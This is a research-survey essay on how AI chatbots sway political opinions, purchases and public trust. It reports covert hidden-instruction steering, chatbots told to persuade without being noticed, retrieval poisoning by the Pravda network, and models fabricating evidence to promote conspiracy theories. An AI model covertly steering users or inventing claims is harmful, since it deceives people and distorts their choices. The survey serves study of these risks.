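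The suggestions had less influence when people only read them as fixed text, so part of the effect comes from writing with them. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reactive Writers* that people writing with an assistant begin by judging its suggestion instead of working out what they want to say. They still feel in full control because they can edit the text.

Warning people that the assistant was biased, before or after they used it, did not reduce its influence. But in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, telling people that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed cut its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. One version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. A warning that the AI favours the other side may give people more reason to resist than a general warning about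 bias. People may also find it easier to resist an argument in a conversation than a suggestion for a sentence they are writing.

Researchers at the University of Washington tested how conversations with biased chatbots affect the political views of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that they added a hidden instruction to everything participants typed, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat." After a short conversation about an obscure subject, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, people tended to move towards the chatbot's side. Views on such subjects are unusually easy to change, so the effect would probably be smaller for abortion or gun control.

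Chatbots can also influence people without being asked to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read summaries based on Wikipedia, and others summaries by GPT-4o, which were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

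Readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia readers. The difference is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full point along the scale. When the researchers told the model to write from a liberal perspective, the shift roughly doubled to 0.21 points. A conservative perspective moved readers 0.11 points the other way, mainly by affecting people who were already conservative. The experiment shows that readers' opinions depend slightly on who writes the summary, but it can't show which summary was fairer, because Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasise.

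In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the senior author, Daniel Karell, says these modest effects could compound for people who often use chatbots to look things up. The eight-week covert chatbot trial gives some reason to doubt this, because users who had more persuasive conversations did not change their views more. An accidental slant also isn't much use to the company supplying the chatbot, because it may help causes the company doesn't care about. But once the company has measured the slant, it can choose whether to correct it.

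### How often people ask about politics

The writing assistant's effect of almost half a point is about as large as the effect of one openly persuasive conversation in the covert trial, 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of hidden instructions in that trial moved people by only 0.05 points. The studies differed both in the issues they covered and in how much they exposed people to them. Everyone in the writing experiments had to write about the issue, whereas users of an ordinary chatbot seldom bring it up.

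*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 per cent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also reports that between 5 and 18 per cent of queries were political in two datasets, one from Grok and the other of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude from the last week of September 2026. In the United States, 5.75 per cent of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation.

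These figures are hard to compare because one counts people and the others count queries or conversations. Most political questions in the two datasets were factual, such as when an election takes place. Such questions give a chatbot little opportunity to argue, although even factual summaries shifted opinion slightly in the history experiment.

Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania are enough to change the result of an election. About 7 million people vote there in a presidential election. If 8 per cent of them used chatbots for election information, a company that served all 560,000 would have to win over one in 28 to reach Naaman's figure. A shift of one percentage point, as in the covert trial, would produce only 5,600 votes.

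Covert steering therefore looks like an unreliable way to win an election, though some elections are close enough that it could change the result. A supplier could also go further than the trial did by slanting its model during post-training, so that no instruction would reveal the slant, or by changing the suggestions in a writing tool, where users choose the subject themselves.

### Which sources chatbots use

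A chatbot that searches the web turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves a set of pages and writes an answer from selected passages, with a few links. Pages it does not retrieve cannot influence the answer. The company that runs the chatbot decides which search index to use, which publishers to pay for access and which kinds of page to trust.

In *What Is AI Reading?*, Muck Rack (2025) classified 27 per cent of more than a million links in chatbots' answers as journalism. The share was 49 per cent for questions that called for recent information. Muck Rack sells software to public relations firms, which have an interest in hearing that press coverage still matters. A count of links also doesn't measure how much each page contributed to an answer. But if the figures are roughly right, a firm that gets a reporter to cover its client has a good chance of reaching chatbot users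 as well.

Public relations and marketing firms also write for chatbots, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024), in *GEO*, tested nine ways of editing a web page on 10,000 questions. They measured a page's visibility by how much of the answer drew on it and how prominently. Adding quotations, statistics or references to sources raised visibility by up to about 40 per cent, while repeating keywords, an old search-engine tactic, did little.

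The experiment also applied the edits to every page behind an answer at once, which is closer to what happens when all firms hire the same kind of consultant. When every page added references, the page that ranked fifth in the search results more than doubled its visibility, and the top page lost about 30 per cent. The weaker competitor gained even though everyone had the same tool. But the system read only the top five pages, so a residents' group whose website ranks fiftieth would have gained nothing. The experiment also used an early model, and suppliers can change how they choose passages at any time.

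Covert operators have also tried to get their claims into chatbots' answers. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently meant more for AI systems than for human readers. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false stories the network had spread, a third of the answers repeated them. In a later study of four chatbots in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, which used different questions, 5 per cent of answers contained false claims and 8 per cent linked to Pravda sites. The links appeared mostly in answers about obscure subjects that reliable outlets had not covered.

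Cheap text therefore seems most useful to operators where few others are competing to have a chatbot use their material. Velez and colleagues suggest that biased sources could move opinion more than the hidden instruction in their study did. A slant from biased sources would also be harder to blame on the supplier, which may not know about it.

### Advertising in chatbots

Google began placing adverts in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). By July 2026, adverts appeared for nearly a third of the commercial search terms in an analysis of Google's AI Mode, and the advertisers were rarely among the sources for the answers (Southern, 2026, *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords*). In a comparison of five shopping categories before the 2026 holidays, clothing and electronics had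 most of the adverts (Southern, 2026, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*).

OpenAI introduced adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users then, so this was about a dollar a year per user. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 businesses had advertised and that the adverts were available in 89 countries. The number of advertisers was 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Growth that fast suggests that many small businesses have joined, but it does not show whether their adverts work.

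The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that only users of ChatGPT's free version and Go plan see adverts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains how ChatGPT chooses the adverts. One system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching adverts, and a specially trained model reads the conversation and suggests candidates. A separate system writes the answer.

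*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot promotes products within its answers. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. A fifth of the books had been randomly labelled "sponsored", so random choices would land on one about 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of those guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

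| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

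The unsponsored books' share of choices fell from 78 per cent with the search engine to 39 per cent with the persuasive chatbot. A seller that does not pay for sponsorship could lose many of its customers, even if its product is just as good. If every seller pays, each may end up with the same share of sales as before, while the supplier keeps the fees.

Hiding the promotion halved its effect relative to the 20 per cent expected by chance, while the reduction from the warning and labels was small enough to be due to chance. A supplier that wants to sell recommendations might therefore earn more by doing it openly. A rule that only requires labels would prevent little of the persuasion.

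The stakes in this experiment were low. Many participants didn't care much which book they got, since about two-thirds swapped theirs for a dollar when given the chance. People choosing a car or a mortgage would probably be harder to influence. About the same share of participants kept their book however the site had promoted it. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them.

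ChatGPT's current adverts are closer to the neutral placement in the second row of the table than to the persuasion in the third. The gap between those rows shows how much more a supplier could offer advertisers by letting them influence the chatbot's answers. According to Ifeng, OpenAI began testing "business-sponsored agents" with some American advertisers in September 2026. If such an agent persuades people to buy its sponsor's products, the experiment's persuasive chatbot will be the better comparison.

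Users do have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products, and found that a roughly twenty-word request for a table defeated the steering. But people have to suspect a problem before they think of asking, and in a study by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of those who talked to unlabelled persuasive chatbots noticed any bias.

Chatbots can also affect sales when no sponsor is involved. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. This would help sellers as a group more than any one seller. Dissatisfied customers would lose influence, since a published review is one of the few ways an ordinary person can affect what strangers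 buy.

### Governments' influence over models

Governments can influence suppliers through law. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek's avoid or refuse to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order directly affects only government purchases, but suppliers that want those contracts have reason to care how officials define neutrality.

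A state can also influence models indirectly, by filling the web with its own text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, found Chinese state media content in training data. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in response to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English. Independent Chinese writers may also be more favourable, or more cautious, than English-language ones, so state media may not account for the whole difference. This kind of influence mostly benefits governments that already control the press in a language few other countries use. It affects foreign models even if their suppliers never deal with that government.

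There is less evidence on whether any of this changes opinions. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen withholds information from users, but in China the authorities already censor other sources. The effect could be larger abroad, where people may use a Chinese model because it is cheap or free, without thinking about its origin.

### What holds suppliers back

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, says the assistant should not pursue an agenda of its own. When OpenAI announced adverts in January 2026, it said they would not influence answers or appear near political topics. Journalists and regulators can check the company's conduct against these promises, but the company can rewrite them.

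Some suppliers also test for bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model the same task from opposing political sides and compares the two answers. It rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 per cent, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 per cent. Two competitors scored higher than Anthropic's own model, which is reassuring. But the results apply only to the instructions each model had when it was tested, and those can change overnight, as Grok's did in May 2025.

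Competition should also discourage bias, because users can switch assistants fairly easily. For example, Velez and colleagues asked participants to have their usual chatbot write a summary of their preferences, which the new assistant could then use. But people leave over bias only if they notice it, and most participants in the writing and shopping experiments did not notice it. Competition also does little about a slant that all the main suppliers share, whether from similar training data or from the same government's rules.

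A supplier caught biasing its chatbot could lose both customers and influence. The mild instruction in the covert trial already put some users off, and arguing more forcefully would probably put off more. Velez and colleagues gave the opening messages of some of those conversations to an assistant with openly persuasive instructions, and a model trained to predict what users like scored its replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones. Once the bias is exposed, rivals' warnings about it could also make the chatbot less persuasive.

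A company's chance of getting caught slanting its chatbot depends on the method. Outsiders can ask the chatbot the same questions every week and look for sudden changes, which would expose an edited instruction like Grok's. They would find it harder to prove that a slant present since training was intentional, or to detect one that appears only for certain users. In the shopping experiment, the supplier did not need to hide the sponsorship, since more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book despite the labels.

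## Effects on public knowledge and trust

When every seller pays to have a chatbot promote its products, the promotions may cancel each other out. If the same happens when both sides of a political dispute use AI, neither gains an advantage, but the public could still end up better or worse informed, more divided, or less willing to believe anything.

### Do opposing arguments cancel out?

Average opinion can stay the same while people move further apart. Suppose half the public rates a policy at 60 out of 100 and the other half rates it at 40. If everyone hears equally persuasive chatbots from both sides, their ratings don't change. If people talk only to the chatbot on their own side and move 5 points towards it, the two halves rate it 65 and 35. The average is still 50, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 30.

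No large experiment appears to have had the same people hear rival campaigns' chatbots argue about a political issue, but researchers have run similar tests on questions of fact. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half had mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

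Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after the debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, after sessions with a single adviser. A single adviser that was right persuaded three-quarters of the people who had started with the wrong answer, while one that was wrong persuaded about half of those who had started with the right answer to abandon it. Accuracy still fell because more people had started with the right answer than with the wrong one. People abandoned a correct answer about half as often in the debates as with a single adviser.

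*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser made no clear difference. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the subject. The final figure is only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and with probably about 90 people in that group, it may not be a real improvement on guessing.

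When AIs argue opposing sides of a factual question, the true side therefore seems to have a slight advantage. But the debaters had equal space and an audience that had agreed to listen to both, whereas most voters hear only one side when a campaign has ten times its rival's reach.

Many political disputes are also about values. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models, which had not been told to persuade. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and talks in small groups. Average opinion on the 65 proposals tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as in the polls.

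However, the deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chatbots left it almost unchanged. Individual opinions spread out slightly after the chatbot conversations, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hearing reasons from a chatbot may reduce partisan disagreement less than hearing them from someone in the other party.

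One small study suggests that making a chatbot balanced reduces its influence but doesn't remove it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 per cent of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 per cent after talking to a balanced one. But 33 per cent also did so after talking to a chatbot that always agreed, so some of the 83 participants probably didn't have firm opinions to begin with. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the claim in *Polarization by Design* that competing elites may push opinion towards either an even split or broad agreement.

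### What people learn from chatbots

People who look up political questions with a chatbot learn about as much as they would from a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in which the two methods were equally effective at increasing belief in true statements and reducing belief in false ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this held even when the chatbots were told to be more persuasive. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey also found that people learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google about American crime rates and vaccine safety.

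Results are less encouraging when somebody tells the model to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a model that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it promoted the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. OpenAI's ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive as the version without safeguards in both directions.

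The truth had some advantages. Arguing against a theory moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, while promoting one moved only 7 per cent that far. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its original level. But the correction came immediately and told people that the first conversation had misled them, an opportunity that rival campaigns and fact-checkers seldom get.

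Participants in the last of the four experiments also wrote social media posts about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share them. After a model had argued against the theory, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 had promoted it, the proportion rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may be reluctant to share under their own names something they only half believe. Operators of anonymous accounts don't face that concern, so false claims may still spread widely through those accounts.

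Whether AI leaves the public better informed also depends on what it replaces. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that researchers should compare chatbots with whatever people would otherwise have used. Chatbots improve knowledge compared with having no information. Tappin reports mixed results when chatbots are compared with material written by experts, including some cases in which chatbot users ended up with less accurate beliefs.

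A persuasive chatbot mostly competes with adverts, leaflets and canvassers, which are often selective or misleading too. Suppose a voter would have seen an advert that makes two claims, one of them misleading, but instead talks to a chatbot that makes 16 accurate claims and 4 false ones. The proportion of false or misleading claims falls from a half to a fifth, but their number rises from one to four. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones, so the voter may not notice the difference. The researchers also suggest that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out which ones matter.

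Chatbots compare less favourably when they replace a reliable source. Bode and Groome report an audit in which most of the chatbots answered questions about when, where and how to vote accurately 92 to 95 per cent of the time. That may be better than asking a neighbour, but someone who would otherwise have checked with the election office is worse off. The chatbots were also less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so Spanish speakers would benefit less.

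### Who benefits from doubt

The evidence does not show a general collapse of trust. In the German newspaper trial, participants who were taught how hard it is to spot AI images trusted the media slightly less but visited the newspaper more. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that the labels had limited effects beyond lowering perceived accuracy. Among Costello's participants, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a model promoted a conspiracy theory, compared with 0.37 after one argued against it. An AI supplier could therefore mislead its users and still gain their trust, at least until someone corrected the false claims.

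In survey data that Bode and Groome describe, election officials' main concerns were the accuracy of AI-generated election content and its effect on public trust in the election process. The survey does not measure whether voters have become more suspicious.

People often judge a possible fake by their politics more than by technical clues. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a recording posted in March 2024, in which Sudan's military leader, General al-Burhan, supposedly ordered soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. A Sudanese fact-checking group found that AI had generated the recording, but only 10.3 per cent of the comments raised that possibility. Most people who distrusted the recording did so because it conflicted with their political views. Some believed it and explained the order away.

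Generative AI gives politicians a chance to dismiss real evidence as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natalia Bueno tested this tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who read about real politicians' scandals and how the politicians responded. According to Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, politicians who falsely called the story fake kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked on voters from different parties but was less successful against video evidence.

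*Cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of the same research, reports that the tactic worked at least as well as an ordinary denial. Much of the tactic's benefit may therefore come from denying the story, whatever the reason given. The experiments predate today's video generators, so video may now offer less protection.

More fakes can make a false denial more believable. Suppose politicians always deny fake recordings of themselves and deny half of the real ones. If 1 damaging recording in 100 is fake, a denial raises the chance that the recording is fake from 1 to 2 per cent. If 20 in 100 are fake, a denial raises it from 20 to 33 per cent. Once politicians learn to deny all the real recordings too, a denial provides no evidence either way, but the chance that the recording is fake is still 20 per cent.

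Politicians with something to hide benefit most from doubt about what is genuine. So do covert operators who only need people to distrust a rival source, since that is easier than getting people to believe an unknown website. Well-known publishers may gain readers because they can vouch for what they publish. A bystander with a phone video of police misconduct loses persuasive power, because a convincing recording used to be hard to fake and now a trusted organisation has to confirm it.

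Unknown writers face similar suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research showing that readers penalise suspected AI writing when they believe they are reading a mix of human and machine text. Any book on Amazon can attract this suspicion, and a first-time author has no earlier work to point to in response.

### Does AI make public argument more uniform?

AI models tend to give similar answers to the same political question. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with essays by models from five companies. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene and giving up on total sterility. Only two of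 the nine human writers made that argument, while others discussed religious purification or the influence of advertising.

The newspaper had invited its writers, probably to get a range of views, so ordinary people's letters may be less varied than these essays. The models also wrote without a person choosing or editing the argument. However, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites experiments that found a similar effect when people wrote with AI. Padmakumar and He found that people's argumentative essays became more alike when they wrote with a model. Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar.

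Asking models for variety only partly helps. When Kim and colleagues told the models to make their essays as different as possible, the proportion of unique arguments rose to between 45 and 82 per cent, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people made. All five models together produced 98 per cent of the arguments made by several people, but only 68 per cent of those made by just one person.

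In a public consultation, an argument that only one person makes can be the most useful, because it may come from local knowledge. A resident who knows that a particular junction is dangerous has to tell the model, because a request for a letter against the scheme may otherwise produce another copy of the standard objection. Losing that detail matters most where officials look for distinct arguments, as American federal agencies do. By contrast, an organisation whose case already matches the models' standard answer benefits whenever someone asks for a letter on the subject.

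Arguments can be similar without expressing moderate opinions. In Kim's study, models took a strong position in 63 per cent of their essays on yes-or-no questions, compared with 76 per cent for people. But Röttger and colleagues found that AI versions of people's opinion pieces made the writers look more extreme. Models may hedge when they choose the position but exaggerate one that a user supplies.

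Uniformity can also make group decisions worse. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that this can happen when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one of them. Suppose 11 councillors each have a 70 per cent chance of judging a proposal correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. If all 11 instead follow one model that is 80 per cent accurate, the council will be right only 80 per cent of the time.

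Some of the narrowing may be avoidable. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who repeatedly use an AI assistant and adapt to its style. In the model, a shared assistant reduces the variety of language across writers, while personalised ones can preserve it under some conditions. This result concerns style, and personalised assistants could still suggest the same arguments to everyone.

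### Remedies and their measured effects

Labels on AI content would do little to limit persuasion, since they mostly reduce goodwill toward reputable senders and leave the message just as persuasive. A warning beforehand may work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants who read a short general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views were better able to resist it. But warnings did not help in the experiments with biased writing assistants. A general warning could also make people resist accurate arguments, such as those a health agency's chatbot makes to correct a rumour.

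Requiring senders to prove they are real people would help ordinary citizens against astroturfing, though there seem to be no trials of how much. In the bus lane example, 400 fake letters against the lane cut the supporters' share from half to a tenth. If an identity check stops 95 per cent of those fakes but also deters a fifth of the 50 residents on each side, the council receives 40 letters for the lane and 60 against, which raises the supporters' share to 40 per cent. The check would not reveal that a company had recruited and paid for real people's letters, so officials would also need to know who organised a campaign.

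Suppliers can make their models harder to use for deception. When Costello and colleagues told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6. It remained about as good at arguing against them. The effect fell partly because the model sometimes would not promote the theory. In other conversations, it still raised belief by presenting true facts misleadingly, which fact-checkers would find hard to correct.

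The newer models in the last experiment had explicit permission to invent evidence, but they used it very differently.

| Model told to promote a conspiracy theory | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

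GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, despite its instructions. This protects the public from a dishonest user, but it also shows that a supplier can make its model argue against a customer's position. That power would be dangerous on questions where the truth is less clear. A covert operator could also avoid the restriction by using a model without safeguards, such as the altered GPT-4o in the first experiment.

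Public bodies could also give people access to a good model that doesn't take sides. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californians either the official voter guide to a 2024 ballot measure or a chatbot that used the guide to answer questions. People with the chatbot were 18 per cent more accurate on detailed questions, answered them 10 per cent faster, and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. The chatbot did not improve their answers to basic questions.

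A week later, people who had been offered the chatbot and those offered the guide did equally well on a similar quiz, taken without either tool. The chatbot also had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. It may therefore be most useful while people are filling in a ballot. Those offered the chatbot were, however, 73 per cent more likely than those offered the guide to look up other measures. That could slightly reduce the advantage of campaigns that can afford to explain their side to every voter.

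Bode and Groome report that election officials often lack access to AI tools, or the time and skills to use them well. Better contact with AI companies could help, though it would make public information depend more on those companies.

AI could also help people check facts and deliberate together. According to *Cry fake news and gain support*, a fact-check can remove the benefit a politician gets from falsely calling a story fake. Carro and colleagues got their best results on disputed claims when people read an AI debate and then took a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

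Replacing the human judges with AI would be cheaper, but the evidence on AI judges' accuracy is mixed. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges with human-like profiles were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge but may have made Claude Sonnet 4 a worse one. With human judges, each claim took about 11 minutes in Rahman's study. At that rate, checking all 37 claims in a typical conversation with Hackenburg's persuasive AI would take one person nearly seven hours.
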